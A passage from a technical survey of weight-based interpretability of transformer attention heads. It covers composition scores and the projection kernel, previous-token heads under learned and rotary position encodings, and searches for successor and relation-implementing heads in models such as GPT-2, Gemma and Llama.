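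A piece with a standout score can also have little measurable effect. When Merullo and colleagues searched all layers before layer 9 for pieces that 9.9's QK matrix reads strongly, they found four in heads that earlier work had not linked to copying. One of these, 8.3.0, scored higher than any piece of a known inhibition head. Head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible next words. In sentences like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on the noun when the noun suits the verb, and about 5% when it doesn't.

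If head 8.3 passes information about the words it attends to on to the name mover, 9.9, strengthening that signal should make 9.9 attend to those words more. Merullo and colleagues added the output direction of component 8.3.0, multiplied by −1,000, to the residual stream. On average, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 attended to rose only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied from text to text. Deleting the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01, although this test would miss any effect the head has on other kinds of text. The link found in the weights was worth investigating, but its strength there did not predict the size of its effect.

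### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute the composition score's problems to its singular values. In many of the highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small, the largest 10 to 100 of the 4,096 weighted squared cosines account for most of the squared score. The overall size of QK matrices is also large in the first layer and smaller in later ones, while OV matrices grow with depth. Value composition scores still tend to be lower where the denominator is larger (rank correlation −0.386), even though dividing by the matrix sizes should remove this difference.

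Their alternative, the projection kernel, discards the singular values. An earlier head can write only into a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and a later head's query can read only from another. To compare the two subspaces:

1. Choose one unit vector in each so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle, θ_1.
2. Repeat with vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, until there are 64 angles.
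3. Add up the squared cosines: projection kernel = Σ_i cos² θ_i.

If the columns of U and U' are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the kernel equals ‖U^T U'‖², so we can compute it with one matrix product, without finding the angles. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. If the subspaces share exactly k directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals k. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, it averages 64²/768, about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

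The projection kernel can be computed from the composition score by first replacing each head's matrix with a projection, which leaves vectors inside the subspace unchanged and removes everything else. This sets all 64 non-zero singular values to 1. The kernel is then the squared composition score of the two projections, multiplied by 64².

This makes the kernel independent of how a head's matrices are split into factors. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix changes its entries but not the subspace it reads from. A rotary embedding is such a multiplication, so the kernel also applies to models with rotary embeddings, for which Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key scores.

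The kernel still depends on the scale of the residual stream's coordinates. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, an earlier head writes along (1, 0), and a later head reads along (1, 1). The squared cosine is 0.5. If the first coordinate is doubled where the later head reads it and halved where the earlier head writes it, the later head receives the same signal, but the directions become (0.5, 0) and (2, 1), and the squared cosine rises to 0.8. With one direction per head, the kernel and the squared composition score both equal the squared cosine, so both change. The gain in layer normalization rescales coordinates on the reading side, so folding it into the weights can change either measure.

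### How well the two measures find known heads

The two measures give mostly similar rankings of all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But for the strongest links, those in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations are −0.25 for query links, −0.11 for key links and 0.19 for value links.

To decide between the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads with roles from the indirect object circuit. They ranked all pairs by each measure and went down the list, recording what share of the heads found so far had a label (precision) and what share of the 36 they had found (recall). The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 if all the labelled heads come first. A random order would score roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

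| Measure | Query links | Key links | Value links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score from single factors | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

On average, the ordinary composition score hardly improves on a random order, which agrees with Merullo and colleagues' finding. The score in the third row uses only W_O from the earlier head and W_Q, W_K or W_V from the later one, as the kernel does, but keeps their singular values. This score achieves less than a third of the kernel's advantage, so most of the improvement comes from discarding the singular values.

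The kernel does poorly on value links, scoring only slightly above 0.25, while linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general-purpose measures of how alike two matrices are, both exceed 0.4. Only one of the kernel's top 20 value links, from 10.0 to 11.3, joins two labelled heads. The channel from duplicate token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 is missing from the top 20, although Merullo and colleagues had found it in the weights and used it to change the model's behaviour. The kernel misses this channel because it counts all 64 directions equally, so the two that match add little to the sum.

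The top query and key links are easier to recognize. They include those from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and two backup name movers, and those from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. So the kernel detects 4.11 as a source for induction heads, even though no single direction dominates the link from 4.11 to 5.5.

In two other small models with labels for the same task, the kernel again had the highest average. It averaged 0.268 against the composition score's 0.141 in BLOOM-560M, and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. For value links in Qwen2, the composition score was slightly better (0.156 against 0.137).

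Head 4.7, which had no label, also stood out in the kernel's results. Many earlier heads write into the subspace that its values read, and its output subspace overlaps with what many later heads read, especially through their keys. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that it might relay information at a single position. Its attention pattern partly supports this: on random text, it puts an average of 36% of its attention on the current position, much more than most heads outside the first two layers. But the residual stream already keeps information at its position without any attention head. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't explain what 4.7 adds, and they don't report removing it.

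### One strong direction or all of them

The projection kernel gives the same weight to a direction that a head uses heavily and one it barely uses. For example, a key direction that the head's queries never match gets full weight, even though it has almost no effect on attention. Merullo and colleagues' method ignores how strongly the earlier head writes a direction but keeps how strongly the later head reads it. It can therefore find a weak signal that the later head reads strongly, like 8.6.2, but it can also give a high rank to a piece that the earlier head hardly uses.

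*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats a head as a set of channels that carry information only when the tokens match particular singular directions and the corresponding singular values are large, and it uses the top singular vectors to describe what the head does. For the inhibition heads, this method would select the pieces that preserved an inhibition score of only 0.04. In other heads, a top direction can be informative. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) examines heads that GPT-2 uses to complete a range of years with a later year. In one QK matrix, the largest direction favours the start of the text, while the second-largest gives its highest score to the relevant year every time.

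Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, keeps all the singular values and changes what the score is compared with. Randomly rotating the earlier head's output directions relative to the later head's input directions gives the squared score its usual chance average of 1/d, in a stream of d dimensions, with a variance of

2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (Σ_k p_k² − 1/d) × (Σ_l q_l² − 1/d),

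where p_k is the share of the later head's squared weight in its k-th input direction, and q_l is the same for the earlier head's output directions. Heads that concentrate their weight in a few directions have a larger variance, so they need a higher raw score to stand out. This deals with part of the objection that a few directions can dominate the composition score.

By this standard, most key links in GPT-2 small stand out, with 55% scoring more than 2 standard deviations above chance and 34% more than 2 below. Wang therefore also compares each link with links of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart, which leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. Head 4.11 has the highest key composition score of all earlier heads with each of the model's five induction heads. The whole-matrix score can therefore be useful for some links if each pair of heads is compared with similar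 pairs. The signal from 4.11 is probably spread over many directions, which also helps because an average over directions detects such signals better.

Wang used a clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities with many links among themselves. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Wang replaced the attention-weighted values of those 30 heads with their averages and measured how much repeating a sequence of random tokens still helped the model predict it. The benefit fell by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Replacing the values of only the five induction heads reduced the benefit by 60.8%, so the community also includes heads that matter but don't look like induction heads. The experiment supports the grouping, but it doesn't test any particular link within the group.

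### Whether one circuit is a fair test

The PR-AUC comparison counts labelled heads rather than correct links. A measure scores higher if it links two name movers that never communicate, and lower if it finds a real link between two unlabelled heads. It can therefore score well by concentrating on the right heads, even if it connects them wrongly.

The labels also cover only part of what the heads do. They come from one kind of sentence, and most of GPT-2's heads have no role in it. Head 8.3 would count as a false alarm, although it may help head 9.9 on ordinary text. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score might detect relationships the labels omit, and suggest testing it on circuits for other tasks. The labels also give each head only one role, although head 10.7, for example, both suppresses copying and attends like an induction head.

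Choosing the labels also involved some judgement. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured attention on repeated random tokens and added high-scoring heads to the previous-token and induction groups. Two of the four induction heads in the original circuit, 5.8 and 5.9, are not on the new list. Such changes could favour one measure over another, especially with only 36 positive examples.

Comparing the matrices with the heads' activity avoids the labels but introduces other problems. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each head in GPT-2 small writes at each of about 100,000 tokens, then tested whether pairs of heads with large combined matrices tend to be active together. The correlation was −0.03 over the whole model and about 0.20 within the middle and late layers. They did not divide the matrix sizes by the composition score's denominator, so two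 heads could appear strongly linked just because their weights are large. Heads may also be active together because they read the same input, even if neither reads the other's output.

Li and colleagues also grouped heads using only their activity on general text and compared the groups with the seven roles in the indirect object circuit. The agreement was 0.37 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the labels. The activity therefore contains some information about the circuit, and a method that finds the same roles in the weights isn't just reproducing a peculiarity of the test sentences.

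Rankings from prompts recover more of the known links. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier components that contribute to a given head on each prompt. An inhibition head appeared upstream of the name movers in 100% of cases, and previous-token heads appeared upstream of induction heads in 98%, both with a median rank of 4. These rankings have an advantage over weight scores because the prompts activate the circuit. A low weight score for one of these known links means the method missed it, but checking a high score for an unfamiliar link requires finding text on which the heads are active and intervening there, as Merullo and colleagues began to do with head 8.3.

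## Previous-token heads and the split between position and content

To explain how head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, or any other previous-token head, finds the position before the current one, we have to look at how the model represents position and what the QK matrix does with that representation. None of the weight measures that link 4.11 to the induction heads explains this.

### Four terms in the first layer

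GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions to the token embeddings. A head in the first layer therefore reads e + p, where e is the token's embedding and p is the position's vector. Leaving normalization aside, its score multiplies out into four terms:

(e_dest + p_dest)^T W_QK (e_src + p_src) = e_dest^T W_QK e_src + e_dest^T W_QK p_src + p_dest^T W_QK e_src + p_dest^T W_QK p_src

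The first term depends only on the two tokens, and the last depends only on their positions. Through the middle terms, the current token can raise the attention score for certain positions, or the current position can raise it for certain tokens.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, made this expansion exact for GPT-2 small. They folded the fixed part of layer normalization into the weights and divided each term by the spreads of the vectors involved. The query bias adds two more terms, one for the source's token and one for its position. To find out which of the six terms matter, they subtracted each from the scores and measured how much the attention changed. The table shows the results for heads 0.1 and 0.7, which they examined most closely.

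| Term | Effect on attention | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | Large | Differs between heads |
| Token–position | Small | |
| Position–token | Small | |
| Position–position | Large | A wave, with high values near the destination |
| Bias–token | Large | Tends to favour rare tokens |
| Bias–position | Large | Rises steadily with the source's position |

Because the mixed terms matter little, one can study position and content in this layer almost separately.

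### How a rotation finds the previous position

Suppose the position vectors run around a circle, so that p_n = (cos nω, sin nω), where ω is the angle between neighbouring positions. Let W_QK be a rotation by that angle:

W_QK = [[cos ω, −sin ω], [sin ω, cos ω]]

This matrix moves every position vector one step forward, so W_QK p_src = p_(src+1), and the position–position term becomes

p_dest^T W_QK p_src = p_dest · p_(src+1) = cos((dest − src − 1)ω).

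The attention score is largest when the source is one position before the destination, and the same matrix works for every destination. A rotation by 2ω would make the head attend two tokens back. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* discusses both kinds of head.

When the circle turns slowly, the score falls off only slightly on either side of the previous position. If the circle makes ten turns over 1,024 positions, for example, ω is about 0.061, and the positions next to the previous one score 99.8% as much as it does. Even if the matrix were large enough to give the previous position a score of 1,000, that score would be only 1.9 higher than its neighbors' scores. Such a head would attend to nearby tokens in general.

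GPT-2's actual position vectors lie roughly on a helix, which is a circle stretched along its axis. *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a blog post that plots them, found that three directions account for about 90% of their variance in GPT-2 small, and that the helix appears in those directions. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models examined had the same shape. Token embeddings lie mostly outside these directions, so adding a token embedding to a position vector mixes them very little. One commenter suggests that the helix lets a head look back a fixed number of tokens by a fixed rotation, as in the calculation above. That would explain why the helix is useful, but the post doesn't test the idea or explain why training produces the shape.

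Training can also find a solution without a rotation. *Sparse attention 4* trains a toy previous-token head with two-dimensional position vectors. The previous position's vector ends up on one side of the line s = (1, 1), and those of the current position and the two earlier ones end up on the other side. The trained matrix is

W_QK = [[−0.41, 1.35], [0.19, −2.25]],

and s^T W_QK s is about −1.1, so positions on opposite sides attract each other. This works for a query that always comes from the same position. In a long text, neighbouring positions would have to alternate sides, and a head would then favour the tokens three and five places back as well.

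The causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones, allows another solution. A score that rises with the source's position is highest for the latest source allowed, which is the current token. If the head also lowers the score of any token identical to the current one, the previous token gets the highest score.

### Joining the pieces of split words

GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words into pieces. For example, " sapiens" becomes " sap" and "iens". The model has to put the pieces back together, which researchers call detokenization. They had mostly studied it by running models on selected words, but Kamoda and colleagues looked for it in the token–token term.

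They fixed "iens" as the destination and computed the term for all 50,257 possible source tokens. In head 0.7, " sap" and "Al" had the highest values, and they form " sapiens" and "Aliens" when followed by "iens". With " Jackson" as the destination, the top five included " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". In head 0.4, "Liber" had a high value when "tarian" was the destination.

To check more than a few examples, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's ranking of source tokens matches how often those tokens precede the destination token in a large collection of web text. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Head 0.7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the twelve heads. Head 0.4 averaged only 0.69 despite its good examples, and head 0.1 averaged 0.40. In head 0.1, the token–token term is largest when the two tokens are the same, so it is suited to finding repeats.

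A head that joins word pieces also has to prefer nearby tokens, since " sap" is irrelevant to an "iens" 300 tokens later. The two purely positional terms create this preference. One rises steadily and the other goes up and down, as a helix would produce, because a position's distance along the axis grows linearly while its place around the axis repeats. For a destination at position 500, applying the softmax to the sum of the two terms puts nearly all the attention on the closest sources.

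Kamoda and colleagues then ran the model on web text and compared its average attention from position 500 with this prediction. Head 0.7 matched it well. Head 0.1 attended mostly to the current token, which the positional terms alone don't predict. Its token–token values run from about −47 to 127 (before the division by 8), while its position–position values run only from about −40 to 0. The current token always matches itself, so the token–token term outweighs the positional one. The mismatch comes from leaving out the token–token term, not from an error in the expansion.

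This check covers only where the heads attend. Kamoda and colleagues didn't test whether removing head 0.7 makes the model handle split words worse. They also note that most words are single tokens and need no joining, so something must switch the process off for them, but they haven't found that mechanism in the weights.

Layer normalization usually just complicates such readings, but here it explains why the first token can be a default target when nothing else scores well. The vector for the first position has a far larger spread than the others. Its raw score is negative, and dividing by this spread brings it close to zero, which is high compared with the scores of other sources. In long texts, the preference for nearby tokens can outweigh this effect.

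*Positional kernels of attention heads*, another blog post, reduces the positional part of each head's attention to a single curve, or kernel. It splits each key into a positional part and a content part, then applies the softmax to the positional scores alone. In the first layer, the kernel is the attention the head would have if every token were the same. Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 have sharp local kernels, 0.5 and 0.11 have nearly uniform ones, and the other seven have kernels that fall off slowly with distance. The kernels change little with the query. They also show differences between heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10, which are all labeled duplicate token heads. Head 0.5 attends to copies across the whole text, while the other two attend mostly to nearby copies.

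Six of the slowly decaying heads have nearly the same kernel, so their combined output can be treated as a single weighted sum over earlier tokens. The post used this to predict, almost entirely from weights, what activates the neurons in the first MLP. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons passed the post's threshold, and most of them corresponded to a topic, language or sentiment. One distinguishes British from American English. Automated methods had labeled it a finance neuron because the web texts that activate it most are price lists full of "£" signs. The calculation treats the softmax's denominator as constant, which the post estimates could make a head's output wrong by up to 25%.

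### Why the expansion gets harder in later layers

The input to layer 0 has two parts, the token and position embeddings. By layer 1, the residual stream also contains the outputs of 12 heads and an MLP, so the attention score expands into 15 × 15 = 225 terms, even without biases. For head 4.11, there are 54 parts and 2,916 terms. Most of these terms don't correspond to a fixed table, because an earlier head's output depends on the text.

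Position also becomes harder to define after the first layer, because earlier heads can compute new kinds of position, such as the number of sentences so far, which no position vector contains. The blog post on kernels therefore treats kernels in these later layers as only a heuristic. It estimates them by averaging each head's keys at every position over about 500 texts, so the method no longer uses weights alone. The results still look sensible. Local kernels are common in layers 2 to 4, while induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 have nearly uniform kernels, as expected for heads that attend to matches at any distance.

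Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which gives two vectors the same score whichever is the query, and an antisymmetric part, whose score changes sign when the vectors swap roles. The one-step rotation needs both parts, since its antisymmetric part distinguishes one step back from one step forward. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) deleted the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix from each head of GPT-2 small in turn. This never raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 0.02, but on an induction task it raised the loss by about 50% for head 4.11 and from 0.21 to 1.77 for induction head 5.1. None of the summary numbers that Li computed from the weights, including the size of the antisymmetric part, predicted which heads would depend on that part.

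### Rotary encoding has one matrix per offset

Most current models have no position vectors and use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle equal to the position times that pair's frequency. If r is the offset, meaning the destination's position minus the source's, the score is

x_dest^T W_Q^T R(r) W_K x_src,

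where R(r) turns each pair backwards by r times its frequency. The QK matrix for offset r is therefore W_Q^T R(r) W_K. At r = 0 the rotation disappears, so the ordinary product W_Q^T W_K describes only how a token attends to itself.

A single pair contributes

|q| |k| cos(r × frequency + phase),

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and key in that pair, and the phase is the angle from the key to the query before any rotation. Suppose that |q| |k| is 10. The table compares a fast pair that turns 1 radian per token, with a phase of −1, and a slow pair that turns 0.001 radians per token, with a phase of 0.

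| Offset | Fast pair | Slow pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 (previous token) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 45 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

The fast pair scores the previous token 4.6 higher than its neighbours, which the slow circle in the GPT-2 calculation could not do. Its contribution also returns almost to its maximum at offsets 45 and 1,000, but other pairs can break these ties. For example, a second pair with a frequency of 0.93, also set to peak at offset 1, contributes −9.9 at offset 45. The slow pair's contribution hardly changes with distance within a few hundred tokens, so the head can use that pair to compare content almost anywhere in a text of that length.

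*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any offset there is a key that scores highest at exactly that offset. In a previous-token head built this way, every query is the same vector and every key is that vector rotated by one step. Making the vectors longer brings attention to the previous token arbitrarily close to 100%. Without position encoding, a single head reading only the token embeddings can't do this. In a text consisting of a start marker followed by the same token twice, the last two positions have identical keys, so neither can get more than half the attention.

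Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the unrotated coordinates match content in the same way at any distance. They behave like a pair with frequency 0.

### Which frequencies models use

Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head, with frequencies from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Barbero and colleagues ran it on ten Shakespeare quotations and measured the average length of the queries and keys in each pair, which limits how much the pair can add to the score. The slow pairs had by far the longest vectors in nearly every layer, while the fast ones were mostly short.

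In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, whatever the tokens are. Their queries and keys closely resemble the construction in the proof. Llama 3.1 8B also favoured the slow pairs.

If slow pairs mainly carry content, a model shouldn't need to rotate them. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch. Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text. But removing it from the fastest quarter gave 4.459, also slightly better than the standard model. The fastest remaining pair still turns 0.1 radians per token, so a model without the fastest quarter may have built its positional heads from that pair. With no position encoding, perplexity rose to 4.859.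 These results show that models can do without the slowest rotations, but they don't confirm what any particular head uses them for.

A purely positional head needs queries and keys that hardly vary between tokens, and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found where these come from. They studied heads in Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B that attend at a fixed offset. Token embeddings in these models share a large common component, and the W_Q and W_K of such heads pick out mainly that component. Every token then has nearly the same query and key, so the score is close to a fixed sum of cosines in the offset:

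score = Σ_l A_l cos(r × frequency_l + phase_l)

The peak comes mostly from the fast and medium frequencies. In Qwen2.5 7B, some heads peak at offsets of 0, 1 or 2, and others at offsets above 500. The patterns persist on random tokens, as expected if they don't depend on content. For heads like these, one typical query and key are enough to predict the preferred offset.

The common component can also come from an MLP. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) examined a previous-token head in the second layer of a 127-million-parameter model. On random text, the head put 99% of its attention on the previous token, but only 3% when they removed the first MLP's output. Replacing that output with its average, which contains nothing about the individual token, restored the attention to 100%. Removing the first layer's attention made no difference. An analysis that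 applied this head's W_Q and W_K only to the token embeddings would miss the MLP output the head depends on.

### Testing the split by intervention

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tests the content side of the split on retrieval heads, which look up a stated fact in a long text. It sets chosen pairs of dimensions in these heads' queries and keys to zero while the model runs. Removing slowly rotating pairs made recall collapse, and removing more of them did more damage. Removing fast pairs, random pairs or the pairs with the longest vectors did not make recall collapse. The result held in OLMo-2, Gemma-2, Mistral and two sizes of Qwen2.5, provided the intervention covered enough heads. It supports Barbero and colleagues' view of the slow frequencies, but vector length, which they used to measure frequency use, was a poor guide to which pairs matter for retrieval.

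*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) gives a more precise figure for Mistral-7B. At every distance tested, the slowest 15 of its 64 pairs carry most of the score between a query and a distant key, about 2.5 times their proportional share. When distant keys were reduced to their slowest 22 pairs, the model could still distinguish between three keys as well as before. The paper also used the weights to find which earlier heads feed the ones that read distant keys. Most of the strongest sources were in the first two layers, and they attend to the previous token much more than heads generally do.

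For positional heads, Li removed only the part of the rotation that gives it a direction. The formula for one pair splits into

cos(r × frequency + phase) = cos(phase) cos(r × frequency) − sin(phase) sin(r × frequency).

The second term changes sign when r does, so only this term distinguishes a token before the current one from a token after it. Without it, the fast pair in the table would give the current token 5.4 and the previous one 2.9. Li deleted this term from every head in three rotary models, one head at a time, and measured the loss on an induction task.

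| Model | Most affected head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In each model, the most affected head was one of the two that attend most strongly to the previous token. The other strong previous-token heads showed almost no effect, perhaps because the function is spread across several heads. By contrast, *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) found that a single first-layer head did nearly all the positional processing in a small model trained on a positional task.

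Li also looked for a sign of previous-token heads in the weights alone. Because rotations give complex eigenvalues, Li measured the imaginary share of the total size of each W_QK's eigenvalues. In the three rotary models, the five strongest previous-token heads typically ranked in roughly the top fifth of all heads on this measure. In four models without rotary encoding, including GPT-2 small, they ranked in roughly the bottom quarter. This doesn't rule out rotation in GPT-2, because a rotation by a small angle ω is almost symmetric and its eigenvalues, cos ω ± i sin ω, are almost real.

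The sign is also not specific to previous-token heads. In Pythia, every head has a large imaginary share at the start of training because random matrices have one. Previous-token heads keep it while most others lose it, but before the behaviour appears, the measure doesn't predict which head will develop it. Li also trained two-layer rotary models with the directional term suppressed from the start. They took about 1.4 times as long to learn induction but still formed heads whose attention peaked one token back. This is possible because a sum of cosines with positive and negative coefficients can peak equally one step back and one step forward, and the causal mask removes the forward peak. So a head without the expected sign in its weights may still be a previous-token head.

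### When content overrides position

One can compute W_Q^T R(r) W_K at every offset r from the weights of a rotary model and see which offsets can score highest. If the head's queries and keys are nearly constant across tokens, this nearly determines where it attends. In other heads, the lengths and phases in the cosine formula change with the tokens, so where the head attends also depends on the text.

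The fast pair in the table gives the previous token 10 and the token three places back −4.2. Suppose a slow pair adds 15 for a token that matches the query's content and nothing for any other. If only the token three places back matches, its total is 10.8, and it gets about 70% of the attention these two tokens share. If it doesn't match, the same weights give the previous token practically all of that attention.

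Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that combines position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. They think the fast rotary pairs select the position and a band of slow pairs produces the default.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, therefore define positional and symbolic behavior for a head on a particular input. A head acts positionally if its scores stay in place when the earlier tokens swap places, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. They prove that a head can do both at once only if its scores are the same for all earlier tokens. To measure the two behaviors in real models, they swap blocks of the prompt and compare the attention before and after.

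In Gemma 2 2B, slower-rotating pairs tended to act symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was nearly uniform. This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding of positional heads at the highest frequencies. The method may explain part of the difference, because the scores average attention over each block, and the effect of a pair that turns 1 radian per token largely cancels out over several tokens.

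Urrutia and colleagues then trained one-head models with a single rotary frequency. Models with a slow frequency failed to pick out the token at a given position, and those with a fast one failed to find a symbol by its identity. Finding the last of several matching symbols required two frequencies, one of which could be zero.

The main test prompt for Gemma lists 256 people with their favourite colours, then asks about one of them. When the question was about the first person, the heads acted mostly symbolically. The heads gradually became more positional as the person asked about moved towards the end of the list, although the weights and the type of prompt stayed the same.

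## Reading every head of a large model automatically

In the studies described so far, researchers usually chose a task or head before reading any matrices. They can also start from a function, such as naming a country's capital, and search all of a model's OV matrices for heads that perform it. The search needs no input text, so it can cover thousands of heads.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched for heads that give the next item in a sequence. They collected tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. They computed each head's expanded OV circuit with effective embeddings, the token vectors after the first MLP. A head passes the test for "Monday" if attending to it gives "Tuesday" a higher output than any other day. The successor score is the share of tokens for which the head passes, and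 a head that scores above one half is a successor head. The test only compares tokens within a sequence, so a head would still pass if it raised an unrelated word more than "Tuesday".

Researchers have found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next-best head.

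Because the score uses effective embeddings, the first MLP might already have turned "Monday" into "Tuesday". To check this, Gould and colleagues estimated what the model would predict directly after that MLP. These predictions were the successor less than 1% of the time and were mostly common continuations, such as "time" after "first". The step from one item to the next therefore comes from the head.

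A sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP's outputs found ten directions, one for each last digit, that partly explain how the head does this. The direction for 2 is present in "2", "32", "February" and "twelve", and multiplying it by W_U W_OV favours numbers that end in 3. Replacing the direction for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" makes the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Swaps to a smaller digit usually failed because the head also favours later items over earlier ones. The ten directions don't account for this preference, and they don't explain days or letters well either.

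To see what head 12.0 does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took 128 passages and replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. About 38% of the head's benefit to the loss came from predicting the successor of a token it attended to. The head also helps to complete acronyms, which a score based only on sequences can't reveal. For example, it attends to "Defense" when the next token is "OSD".

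On each of 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list, head 12.0 made a larger direct contribution to the correct answer than any other head. Gould and colleagues conclude that the head is necessary for this task, but the test only compares the heads' contributions and doesn't show that the model would fail without head 12.0.

Selecting heads by where they attend can also pick the wrong ones. Successor heads tend to attend to the current token, so *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) used this pattern to choose five candidates in each of three models, then removed them. In OLMoE, this lowered accuracy on sequences by only 1.7 percentage points, whereas removing the model's previous-token heads lowered it by 57.6. In OLMo 1B, removing the candidates lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but they were all in the first layer, where removing five random heads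 lowered it by 57.5 on average.

### From one relation to twenty

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this kind of search into a general method called MAPS. It works as follows:

1. Compute the head's table W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E), with one column for each token the head might attend to.
2. Define a relation as a list of token pairs (s, t), such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo).
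3. For each pair, check whether t is among the k highest entries in the column for s.
4. Calculate the share of pairs that pass:

relation score = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ_(s,t) [t is among the top k in column s]

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The target has to rank above nearly the whole vocabulary, unlike in the successor test. Elhelo and Geva used k = 10 for most relations and k = 1 for copying. They raised these to 25 and 3 for Llama-3.1, because its vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word. To find heads that suppress the target, they applied the same test to the lowest entries.

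They tested 20 relations in Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, Phi-2, and GPT-2 xl. The relations are factual (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative), algorithmic (word to first letter) or translations.

A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. For capitals in GPT-2 xl, this means at least 7 of 43 pairs. That is a low bar for calling a relation a head's function, but it is far above chance. Elhelo and Geva also applied the test to random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as those of the real OV matrices. None passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads (21%). The comparison is imperfect because the random matrices have full rank, unlike real OV matrices.

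In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads passed the test for capitals, and the best scored 98%. One head in Pythia 12B mapped every tested year to the following year. In most models, very few or no heads mapped words to their homophones.

Many heads passed the test for several relations. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads with a function had functions in more than one of the four categories, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. A head can pass for several relations without having several separate functions. With k = 10, the top tokens in the column for "Denmark" can include both "Copenhagen" and "Danish", so a head that promotes anything related to a country could pass the tests for both capitals and languages. Looking at directions inside a head can help separate its functions. *Beyond Components* found different directions in head 9.6 for salient entities and for the start of a sequence.

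MAPS also recovered heads that researchers had found by running models. In GPT-2 small, it identified all three name movers and both negative name movers from the indirect object circuit. It found 21 more name-copying heads. Wang and colleagues had labelled six of these as backups. It missed one backup name mover and one backup negative head.

### What happens when the model runs

To compare the scores with the heads' behaviour, Elhelo and Geva inserted each source word into four prompts, such as "This is a document about England". They took every head's output at that word, multiplied it by the unembedding, and calculated the relation score from the result. They did this once with the head's attention fixed on the source word and once with its normal attention. The table shows how well the scores from each version correlated with the score from the weights.

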